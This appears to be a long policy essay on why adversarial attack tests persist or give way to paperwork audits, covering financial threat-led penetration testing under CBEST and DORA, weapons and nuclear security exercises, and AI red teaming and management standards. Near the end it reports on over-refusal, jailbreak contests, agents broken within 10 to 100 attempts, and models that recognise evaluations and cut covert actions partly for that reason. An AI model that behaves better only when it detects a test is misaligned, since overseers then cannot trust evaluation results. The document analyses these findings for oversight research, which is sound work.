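Firms can also prepare for a test and neglect everything else, as merchants may have done with their scans. The Gujarat auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its pollution controls harder on the day of the visit. A good planning rule makes a firm look for hazards that no outside tester has thought of.

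The weakness of planning rules is that a firm can write a plan without acting on it. A Massachusetts law required users of toxic chemicals to write plans to reduce them, but not to follow those plans or make them public. Coglianese and Lazer accept that planning rules will achieve little unless the regulator can ensure that firms take the public's goals seriously and carry out their plans. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can produce benefits, but that these are probably too small or unreliable for the strategies to be the main means of environmental protection.

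Power takes a more sceptical view in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. He traces the growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. He argues that organisations reshape their work so that auditors can check it, and that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. Audits can then reassure the public even when they reveal little, and they can persist because people wanted reassurance.

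Old-style Gujarat audits fit this description. The regulator thought they were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them only cursorily, but plants still had to submit one every year. Industry sued unsuccessfully to end the requirement, arguing that nobody followed up on the reports. The engineering colleges measured the same pollution without much trouble, so difficulty of measurement cannot be the excuse. Similarly, TRUSTe kept relying mainly on what applicants told it, even after SiteAdvisor had shown that software could detect spam and spyware on a large scale.

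Coglianese and Lazer's argument is stronger for break-ins, because predicting a break-in is much harder than measuring pollution. But it does not justify giving up tests. American food inspectors could review a processor's records and also take their own samples.

### Where testing should survive

Each cause implies conditions under which attack tests should last. The table compares these with the schemes of the past fifty years.

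| Cause | Attack tests should survive where | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The audited party chooses and pays | Whoever would suffer from a break-in appoints the testers | Mixed: government staff ran the Orange Book's penetration tests, but smart-card vendors pay for theirs |
| Records are cheaper | A break-in would cost far more than the test, or software can do the testing | Fits smart cards and the scans of online shops |
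| Auditors agree more easily about records | Testers share a method and a scoring system | Fits smart cards, with their attack-potential scores |
| A failed test can be used in court | The law requires the test, or the findings stay confidential | Weak: product schemes keep findings confidential, but have other reasons to |
| Skilled testers are scarce | A few tests can serve many customers | Fits chips, because card makers reuse the chip's certificate |
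| Buyers want a yes or no | A product cannot pass without the test | Fits smart cards and the payment-card standard, which requires a retest after repairs |

Smart cards appear in most rows, so their history cannot show which of these conditions kept the attack tests going.

A more informative case would be a scheme for large organisations that all run different systems, where each test is expensive, needs rare skills and serves only one client. The cost and the shortage of skills should make testing disappear there. If testing lasts because a regulator with something to lose insists on it, then a determined authority can overcome both obstacles.

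## 2014 to 2026: rules that require live attack tests

Each large bank runs its own mix of systems, a realistic attack on one takes months and uncommon skills, and one bank's results are a poor guide to another's. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union have nevertheless been adding attack tests to their supervision since 2014.

The Bank of England launched CBEST, a programme of threat-led penetration tests, in 2014. Testers attack the live systems of a bank, insurer or other important financial firm, copying the methods of the criminals or foreign states most likely to target it. The Bank's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) describes the aim as helping firms find and fix weaknesses that could cause problems across the financial system.

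The European Central Bank (ECB) followed in May 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common method that national authorities could choose to adopt. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the current edition, argues that an ordinary penetration test is too narrow because it often examines one system in isolation. A real attacker might trick an employee, use her login to reach a second system and move money from a third.

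The law now requires the most important firms to undergo live attack tests. The EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. Its article on these tests, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires one on live systems at least every three years, though the authority can ask a firm to test more or less often.

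### One DORA test from start to finish

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. They cover systemically important banks, central counterparties (which stand between the two sides of a trade), the largest insurers and exchanges, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can excuse a firm whose importance or risk does not justify a test.

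Suppose the ECB, which supervises the euro area's most significant banks, notifies one of them that it must undergo a live attack test. The bank appoints a control team, a few senior employees who run the test in secret under a code name. The team does not tell the bank's defenders, known as the blue team, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual.

The control team has six months to propose a scope document. The document lists every critical function of the bank and gives a reason for including or excluding each one. For example, the team might include payments and online banking but exclude securities trading. For each system in scope, the team sets flags, which are objectives for the attackers, such as gaining the ability to alter a payment. The bank's management body and the ECB's test managers must both approve the document. The bank can therefore exclude a weak system,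 but it must justify the choice in writing to its supervisor.

An outside company then gathers threat intelligence, which usually takes about four weeks. It looks for employees' leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and careless posts by staff, and works out which groups might attack the bank and how. The company proposes attack scenarios in a report, which must include one that interrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. The head of the control team picks at least three of these scenarios. One of those chosen may involve an imagined future threat, but the rest must be based on the intelligence.

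The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers might break into a supplier's account, use it to send a convincing email to the payments department, and work their way towards the payment system. They report to the control team and the test managers at least weekly. If they can't get past one stage, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login on the internal network, so they can test how far an intruder could go from there.

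If the defenders notice something, the control team stops the alarm from spreading and tries to keep the test secret. With the authority's approval, the head of the control team can let the attackers and defenders work together openly if the test threatens to damage data or disrupt a critical service and cannot continue any other way. The time they spend working together counts towards the 12-week minimum, so a bank can meet it with a shorter secret attack.

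When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks to write a report that lists the routes they tried, the flags they reached and any leg-ups. The defenders match each step against their own logs. Within ten weeks after the attack ends, the two sides replay it together and try variations the testers had no time for.

The replay can explain a failure that a log review would miss. If the testers copied a customer file and the log recorded it, but nobody received an alert, then the logging worked and the bank needs to fix its alert rules.

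Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each finding, the plan lists the root cause, the proposed repair, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing.

The authority finally issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. It lists the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack, whether the bank used its own staff as testers, and the documents the authority examined. It need not mention the flags, so a bank can receive the same attestation whether the testers reached all of them or none. The ECB says a TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail. The attestation exists mainly so that authorities in other EU countries accept the test. A customer who saw only the attestation would learn very little about the bank's security.

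The bank's supervisors learn much more. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), they assess the results and the remediation plan, and follow up on both. The ECB can also refuse an attestation or require a new test if the bank broke the rules, for example by letting its defenders learn of the test in advance.

### Who may carry out the attack

A significant bank must use outside testers every time. Other firms may use their own staff, but must use outsiders for every third test. With one test every three years, outsiders might test such a firm only once in nine years. A team that mixes staff and outsiders counts as internal. The European Union's *Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT* (2022) requires the authority to approve internal testers and check that the firm has avoided conflicts of interest. Threat intelligence must always come from an outside company.

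The tested bank chooses and pays its outside testers, just as the Gujarat factories chose and paid their auditors. But it may not sign the contract if the ECB's test managers think the testers don't meet the legal requirements. The team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each, and the firm must supply five references. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire testers who don't meet the requirements if it takes steps to reduce the risk.

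A team of that size working full time for 12 weeks would put in about 180 person-days, although the rules do not require everyone to work full time. The test managers also take part in every phase, so it would be hard for testers to hide a lack of effort from them. But the managers do not repeat any of the attacks, unlike the engineering colleges in Gujarat, which repeated the auditors' measurements. If the testers report that they found no way in, the managers have to judge from the plan and the weekly reports whether the testers tried hard enough.

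British regulators strongly encourage firms to change testers between CBEST assessments and ask for an explanation when they do not. Changing testers limits overly close relationships between firms and testers and brings in people with different methods.

### What the testers found in British finance

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets. The testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Each tactic is a single step, and one break-in can involve many. The Bank does not say how many tactics failed or at how many firms the testers reached their final targets, so a success rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

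Testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, and passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets or open file shares. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some firms had not separated their software development systems from the ones that serve customers. Others had tuned their monitoring tools so poorly that they missed the early stages of an attack.

Many of these are failures of controls that the firms had probably documented. A large bank almost certainly has a password policy and a monitoring system. The attacks showed where staff ignored the policy or the system did not work well enough.

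The firms also rated their own handling of threat intelligence and scored above target in all four areas. The self-assessments and the attacks measured different things, since a firm can study attackers well and still store passwords badly. Even so, a supervisor who saw only the scores would have had a more favorable view of the firms than one who also saw the attack results.

These weaknesses are not new. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) said its findings "again" highlighted basic security practices. Different firms may take part each year, so this does not show that firms ignore their own results, but one firm's test does not seem to have led other firms to fix the same problems. The regulators have paid more attention to repairs. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024), the programme's guide for participants, added advice on documenting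 repairs, and the 2025 thematic asks firms to check that a repair reduces the risk.

It is too early for similar results from DORA. If an authority had notified a bank on 8 July 2025, the day the detailed rules took effect, the process would have lasted until early September 2026, even with instant approvals. That allows six months for scoping, four weeks for threat intelligence, 12 weeks for the attack, ten weeks for the replay and eight weeks for the summary and plan.

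### Weapons that officials thought secure

American law requires realistic operational tests before a major weapon system goes into full production, and the Pentagon's test office has made simulated cyberattacks part of those tests. In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the test reports from 2012 to 2017 and found that testers had routinely discovered critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development.

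The testers seldom needed advanced methods. One team of two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one case the testers caused a system to reboot, and its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for it.

The officials in charge of these programmes told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed test results as unrealistic. Their confidence came partly from the controls they had installed. One system restricted what each type of user could do, as a control catalogue would require, so a reviewer who checked only whether the control existed would have passed it. But the system sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

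Programmes did not always fix the flaws that testers found. One had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. The testers also had limited time and scope, and GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total.

GAO reviewed the subject again in March 2021 and found that programmes were testing more and had better access to experts. But three of the five it examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. A contractor without such requirements can reasonably ask for more money to fix whatever the testers find, much as Weissman's Navy vendors did. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, which left fewer people to check the quality of the tests that were still required.

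### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, tests the plants' guards with mock assaults. The guards have to stop a team playing terrorists, armed with weapons that fire laser pulses instead of bullets, from reaching equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor core.

In the 1990s the NRC's exercises found significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants it tested. The agency cancelled the programme in 1998 but restored it within months, after public criticism. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress made the exercises mandatory. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to evaluate each plant's security with such exercises at least every three years, and to report to Congress every year. If an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant has to repair it or put a temporary measure in place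 before the inspectors leave.

The older exercises also show how a test can become easier while keeping the same name. GAO reported in 2003 that plants knew the date well in advance and had added guards or barriers for the exercises. The mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics and carried unrealistic weapons. Plants need some notice so they can have a second set of guards on duty in case of a real attack, but adding guards to the exercise itself makes the result a poor guide to how well the plant is defended on an ordinary night.

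In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so its staff might have to attack their colleagues. The arrangement looked bad, although the NRC reduced the risk that the attackers would go easy on the guards by setting the team's standards and running the exercises.

### France's 25-day evaluation

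France has taken a cheaper approach for ordinary products. In 2008 its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, introduced a certificate called CSPN, or first-level security certification. A vendor hires a licensed laboratory to check the vendor's claims about a product and try to break it. The laboratory is normally allowed 25 working days of effort, plus ten if the product contains cryptography. ANSSI reads the laboratory's report and decides whether to certify the product.

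The fixed budget discourages the laboratory from spending months on documents, which was a complaint vendors made about Orange Book evaluators. Buyers also know roughly how much effort went into the attack, which they can't learn from a Common Criteria certificate. But 25 days is about a twentieth of the 24 person-months that Weissman recommended for an operating system. It may be enough for a small encryption tool, but a large product could easily contain flaws that the laboratory had no time to look for.

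CSPN makes attack testing cheap and keeps it compulsory, but it does not solve the problem, shared with the Common Criteria, that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Its tests also use no threat intelligence and involve no defenders, because the laboratory tests a product on a bench, not an organisation in operation.

### Cost, danger and coverage

Cost is the main reason banks do not undergo these tests more often. The ECB says it treats three years as the normal interval because of the resources and expense involved. The European Union expected only a small percentage of financial firms to pay for DORA tests. In 2024 the British regulators introduced STAR-FS, a related scheme for a wider range of firms, and they encourage the sector to adopt it.

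A bank that undergoes one 12-week live attack test every three years is being tested about 8% of the time. It will probably replace some of its software before the next test, and the Bank of England describes good basic security as a continuous effort. The gap is a reason to run smaller, more frequent tests between the large ones, but it doesn't justify relying on control records, which would not have revealed how the attackers got in.

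Live tests can also cause damage if testers crash a payment system, corrupt customer data or leave a hidden way in for someone else. DORA's detailed rules therefore require insurance, a way to shut down the testers' tools, and the removal of those tools afterwards. The head of the control team can suspend the attack if it threatens a critical service. These precautions reduce the danger but do not remove it, which helps explain why regulators insist on experienced testers even though that worsens the shortage of them.

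The same precautions make the attack less realistic. Testers work from a plan that the control team and the authority have approved, and the ECB expects contracts to forbid blackmail, bribery and threats against employees, all of which a criminal gang might use. Leg-ups help because testers who cannot bribe a clerk can instead receive a clerk's login and find out what a bribed clerk could do, although this does not show how likely a clerk is to accept a bribe.

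Testing three scenarios also leaves many possible attacks untried, and the bank helps choose the scenarios. The rules partly address this by having the two teams explore other attack routes after the replay.

### What the surviving tests have in common

The five designs differ most in what happens after a bad result.

| Test | Who orders it | Who chooses and pays the attackers | Who sees the findings | How often | What follows a bad result |
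|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | British financial regulators | The firm, from accredited companies | The firm and its regulators; the public gets anonymous themes | Regulators decide | A repair plan that regulators follow |
| DORA test of a significant bank | The ECB, under EU law | The bank, but the ECB can object | The bank and its supervisors | At least every three years, unless the authority changes this | A repair plan that supervisors follow |
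| CSPN | The vendor applies | The vendor, from licensed laboratories | The vendor and ANSSI; the public gets a summary | For each certified version | No certificate |
| US weapons tests | Congress and the Pentagon's test office | Military test agencies attack, with public money | Defence officials and Congress; much is secret | Before full production, and sometimes later | Officials repair the flaw or accept the risk |
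| US nuclear exercises | Congress, through the NRC | The industry supplies and pays the attackers, under NRC rules | The plant and the NRC; Congress gets a yearly report | At least every three years | Repairs or temporary measures before inspectors leave |

In four of the five schemes, an organization other than the tested party decides that the test will happen, and that organization would also have to answer for a disaster. A central bank has to deal with the consequences if a large bank's payments stop, and the armed forces have to fight with the weapons they buy. CSPN is the exception because vendors can choose not to apply, but ANSSI still decides what applicants must go through to get the certificate.

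An authority also sees detailed findings in every case, so it does not have to rely on a certificate or a statement that a test took place. Under DORA, supervisors receive the summary and the repair plan along with the attestation, which, like any other record, would be uninformative on its own.

Several schemes set minimums that are hard to lower without public notice. An attack test under DORA must last at least 12 weeks, and shortening that minimum would require a public change to the regulation. DORA's three-year interval between tests is less firm, because the authority can lengthen it for a particular bank. A minimum frequency also doesn't ensure that attackers make a serious effort. GAO's complaints about the nuclear exercises concerned how hard the attackers tried as well as how often the exercises took place.

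A bank also keeps its licence and gets its attestation even if its testers reach every flag, although it then has expensive repairs to make. It therefore has less reason to hire weak testers than a vendor does when its certificate depends on the result. But a supervisor has to keep pressing for the repairs, and the weapons programme that fixed one flaw in 20 is an example of what can happen when nobody presses hard enough.

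The list does not include independent payment. Private companies pay for the attackers in four of the five schemes, which supports the earlier conclusion that payment by the client tends to weaken tests rather than eliminate them.

This doesn't prove that these features cause schemes to keep their tests. The five schemes were chosen because they require attacks, and a search might well find others that had the same features but dropped their tests. The features also tend to occur together in fields where a failure could be catastrophic, so fear of catastrophe may explain both why the rules are strict and why the tests have lasted. DORA's requirement is also less than two years old, which is too recent to say that it has lasted.

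The NRC's reversal in 1998 is slightly better evidence, because the same agency regulated the same plants before and after. The NRC cancelled the exercises when it was free to do so, then restored them because of public criticism. Congress later required them by law. But the attacks of 2001 happened between the reversal and the law, and might have kept the exercises going without it.

TIBER-EU could provide a fairer comparison. National authorities could choose to adopt it from 2018, and some did so earlier than others. A researcher with access to supervisors' files could compare similar banks in countries that adopted it early with those in countries that adopted it late, to see whether the tests continued, how much they covered and whether the banks fixed the weaknesses the testers found.

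## 2022 to 2025: red teaming and management standards arrive in AI

Developers organised the first red-team tests of large AI models without an order from any regulator, and they chose the testers and decided how much to publish. Meanwhile, standards bodies were writing management standards for AI modelled on ISO/IEC 27001. By 2025 a developer could promise red-team tests and hold a certificate for how it managed AI risk, but a buyer could not learn from either one how hard anyone had tried to make the model fail.

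### From laboratory practice to public promises

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-team exercise yet.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises, including that one. Some developers recruited experts in fields such as national security and medicine. Two of the exercises, including one on OpenAI's GPT-4, lasted six or seven months before release. Other exercises used paid crowdworkers or conference visitors, who had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. DeepMind had language models write the attacks on its model Gopher.

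Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks from one of its red-teaming exercises with crowdworkers. Some of the testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce in the time they had, so harder attacks may have gone untried despite the large total.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report red-team results to the government. It defined AI red teaming broadly, as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Feffer and colleagues objected that this definition did not specify who should test, with what resources and for which harms. The order also did not specify any result that would require a developer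 to hold back a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework setting thresholds for severe risks and explaining how it would stay below them. They also endorsed red-team tests, among other practices. The frameworks gave auditors written rules to check, but each company wrote its own, so a compliance audit would check a company's testing only against the standards it had set for itself.

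Feffer and colleagues thought much of the public talk about red teaming came close to "security theater". All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed the problems instead, but they usually published too little for outsiders to tell. Only half of the exercises produced public examples of harmful output, and none had a full public account of its cost.

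The critique dates from January 2024 and is based on six public exercises, so it is a better guide to what companies disclosed than to what they did. It also criticised how developers ran the tests, although in every case red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

### How an AI red-team test runs

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse to help with fraud and wants to know whether a swindler could still get it to write phishing emails to hospital staff.

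The red team starts with a threat model, which describes the attacker, his aims and his means. A swindler, for example, might have a free account and a few spare evenings. If the developer plans to release the model for download, the swindler might also be able to retrain his own copy. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own tests, divides a threat model into the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness they exploit and the impact. The actor need not be hostile, because an ordinary user can also run into harmful output.

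Next the team needs access to the model. Testers who use the public interface test the model together with any filters around it. If the developer also gives them a version without safeguards, they can find out what the swindler would gain by getting past those safeguards. A chatbot that writes clumsy phishing emails even without safeguards is less worrying than one that writes convincing ones. The testers should record the exact version they tested, since the developer may change the filters a week later.

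The team then tests the system by hand or with software. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers, of which 20 relied on people alone and 42 also used AI to write prompts or find errors in the answers. The rest used automated searches or targeted one part of the system. The papers also assumed attackers with different abilities. Some attackers could only type prompts, while others could tamper with the training data.

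The team must then decide which attempts succeeded. An email asking nurses to update their passwords could be a phishing lure or an ordinary notice from the IT department, so the team needs a written scoring guide. Reading 10,000 answers by hand is slow, so teams often have a second AI model do the scoring.

Automated scoring can go badly wrong when successful attacks are rare. If 100 of the 10,000 answers are harmful, and the scorer catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones, it flags 90 + 198 = 288 answers, fewer than a third of which are harmful. People have to check all 288, and they will still miss the other ten harmful answers unless they also read a good part of the rest.

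Feffer and colleagues listed questions that a good red-teaming report would answer. These questions include which version the team tested, what access and time the testers had, how the team defined success, who will fix each problem and how anyone will know that the fix worked. The researchers also wanted reports to name the important risks that the team did not test. A developer has good reason to keep successful prompts private, but it could publish the hours and costs of testing with little danger.

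### Where it differs from a penetration test

A chatbot may refuse to write a phishing email 49 times and comply with the same request on the fiftieth, whereas a stolen password either works or doesn't. If a prompt succeeds 2% of the time, a tester who sends it once has a 98% chance of seeing a refusal, while one who sends it 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one success.

Repeats also complicate the arithmetic of a clean result. A run of 300 independent failures puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 1%. But suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 prompts, each sent ten times. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the team has only 30 independent results:

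1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The bound is then 9.5%. Real answers vary somewhat, so the true bound lies between the two figures, but a reader who knows only that the team made 300 attempts cannot tell where.

Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful also takes more judgement than confirming a break-in. HHS OIG's testers knew they had got into the hospital's application because they could see the account settings. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with outputs that the researchers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. Two competent teams could therefore get identical answers from a chatbot and report different failure rates.

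Repairs are less dependable too. Adding a second login factor to the hospital's application would stop any attacker from logging in with just a stolen password, but a chatbot trained to refuse the prompts that worked may still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. Weissman's testers could read the code to see where else a designer had made the same mistake, whereas a model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can inspect it that way. Broader training can also make models too cautious. Feffer and colleagues cite tests in which models would not explain how to buy a can of Coke.

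AI red teaming is also a younger profession than penetration testing. Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology-policy blog, reported on a workshop in October 2024 where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, a former penetration tester, compared the two fields. Penetration testers have settled rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when, but for AI flaws his best option was to write a paper and post it online. A flaw in a model that other companies build on affects all of them, and it was unclear whom he should warn.

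### Safeguards under attack in 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers. They offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

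But that version of the filters refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team built a more usable version, which let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attacks, compared with 86% when the model had no filters. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two contests had different rules as well as different filters, so comparing them does not show exactly how much security was lost by making the filters more usable.

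The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The effort required was rising, however. For questions about biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Weissman thought a penetration test could give this kind of bound on the skill and work an intruder would need. The comparison covers only two models, and a different team might have been faster or slower.

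*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that tested 22 AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or moving money. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000, or about 3.3%, succeeded. As with password guessing, a low success rate per attempt protects little unless something limits the number of attempts. The researchers found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

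### Models that can recognise a test

DORA's rules keep a bank's defenders unaware of a coming test attack so that they behave as usual. An AI developer cannot be sure that a model will behave as usual during a test, because it may respond differently to inputs that look like one.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models were asked to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Models that can make this distinction when asked may not act on it unprompted, so the experiment does not show that the ability changes test results.

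Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, came closer to showing a changed result in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by withholding information its user needed. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied how aware the models were of being tested, more awareness led to fewer covert actions. Some of the drop may therefore reflect recognition of the test, but the experiment does not show exactly how much.

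The possibility that a model recognises a test weakens clean results more than bad ones. If a chatbot writes a phishing email during a test, the safeguard has failed whether or not the model recognised the test. If it refuses, the tester has to ask whether it would also refuse a real swindler. More realistic scenarios help, but the tester can rarely be sure they are realistic enough.

### Management standards for AI

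NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation should evaluate the security and resilience of its AI systems and document the result. The organisation chooses its methods, which can include red teaming. Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* pointed out that the framework does not lead to a certificate.

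ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI published in December 2023, works much like ISO/IEC 27001. It has 38 controls of its own and also requires a developer to assess how its AI systems affect people. One control calls for the developer to define and document how it verifies and validates its systems. As with penetration tests under ISO/IEC 27001, an auditor can ask for red-team reports if the developer's procedure calls for such tests. If the procedure relies on ordinary quality checks, the auditor can question whether they suit the risks, but the standard does not explicitly require adversarial testing.

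ISO/IEC 42006, published in mid-2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies against 42001, including what their auditors must know. This matters because c:cure had struggled to find qualified auditors. Better auditors may notice that a developer's tests are weak, but they are still auditing a management system. Advai (2025), a British company that sells AI testing and certification, therefore claimed too much when it presented the new standards as ensuring rigorous tests of particular systems.

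The accounting firm EY hoped to sell AI audits, but its technology chief, Nicola Morini Bianzino, told Axios that an audit might look more like risk management at a bank than like a certifying mark, because he did not know how, technically, anyone would award such a mark. Senator John Hickenlooper wanted to establish criteria for outside auditors and a way to certify them. He feared that without a clear baseline, companies would hire the cheapest auditor to tick off requirements.

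### ISO's unfinished standard for red teaming

A common method for red-team tests would answer part of Feffer and colleagues' complaint. ISO and IEC registered a project to develop one, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025), on 15 April 2025. It is meant to cover terms, risks and objectives, and how to plan, carry out, document and report a test, for all types of AI systems. In August 2026, the German standards body's page on the project, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage at which nobody outside the committee can use it. The general part of the series, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), came out in November 2025 and applies existing software-testing standards to AI.

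In April, Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced a more specific proposal to standardise tests of generative AI, including red teaming. The project, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, has a working draft, but it builds on Part 7, which is unfinished.

Even when it is finished, Part 7 will only offer guidance, which developers could ignore. A European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, is firmer. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, it requires developers to test the security of AI systems before release, including their behaviour under misuse, and encourages them to use independent testers. HackerOne sells such tests, so it has an interest in reading the standard as calling for more of them.

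### How a test becomes a record

An auditor can check a company's red teaming without attacking its models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how to audit model developers against the Alliance's catalogue of AI controls. For the control on managing audits, the auditor determines whether technical audits such as red teaming are "formalized and documented". For secure development, the auditor samples models and confirms that each underwent adversarial testing before release.

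Suppose the chatbot's developer has two employees spend an afternoon trying to make it write phishing emails, while a rival pays outside experts to attack its own chatbot for six months. An auditor could find both companies compliant, because each has a written procedure, a dated report and records of the repairs. The first company's records may look tidier, because it probably found fewer problems to repair.

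In addition to the date, the guidelines ask the auditor to check that the exercises keep up with new kinds of attack, that the findings lead to better safeguards, and that the company retests repaired models, under adversarial conditions where applicable. The guidelines also call for professional judgement, and a good auditor would notice that an afternoon is a short time for such an exercise. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the companion volume for companies that build applications on models, tells auditors to look for records of red-team or penetration tests by independent specialists.

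But the controls on testing and prompt filtering don't set a minimum number of hours or attempts, or the share of attacks a model must withstand. Two auditors could agree that a report exists but disagree about whether the test was any good. The Cloud Security Alliance could reduce this disagreement by having auditors record the details that Feffer and colleagues list, or repeat a random sample of the attacks, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

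### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires audits of a narrower kind of AI, software that scores or selects job applicants. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year to measure how applicants of each sex and race fare, and must publish a summary. The audit measures results, so it is more direct evidence than a file of procedures, although it isn't an adversarial test.

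The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum.

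In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The other employers may have been exempt, because the law applies only if the software's score is decisive, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a human decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its use meets these conditions, and two employers could use the same software while only one of them needs an audit. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

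Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results, because those results could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, and suggested that the employers' discretion may explain this. The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and the researchers knew of no complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while his own auditors found at least 17 possible cases.

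The audits that did appear were often incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of them up to November 2024 and found that many left out applicants whose sex or race was unknown. In their example, 20 more women apply without stating their sex, and the software rejects them all. Counting them would lower the women's selection rate to 40 out of 120 and their ratio from 0.8 to 0.67. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two.

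*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules left much to the auditor, including what software access to seek, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Factories in Gujarat, by contrast, knew that they had to be audited and what the auditor was supposed to measure.

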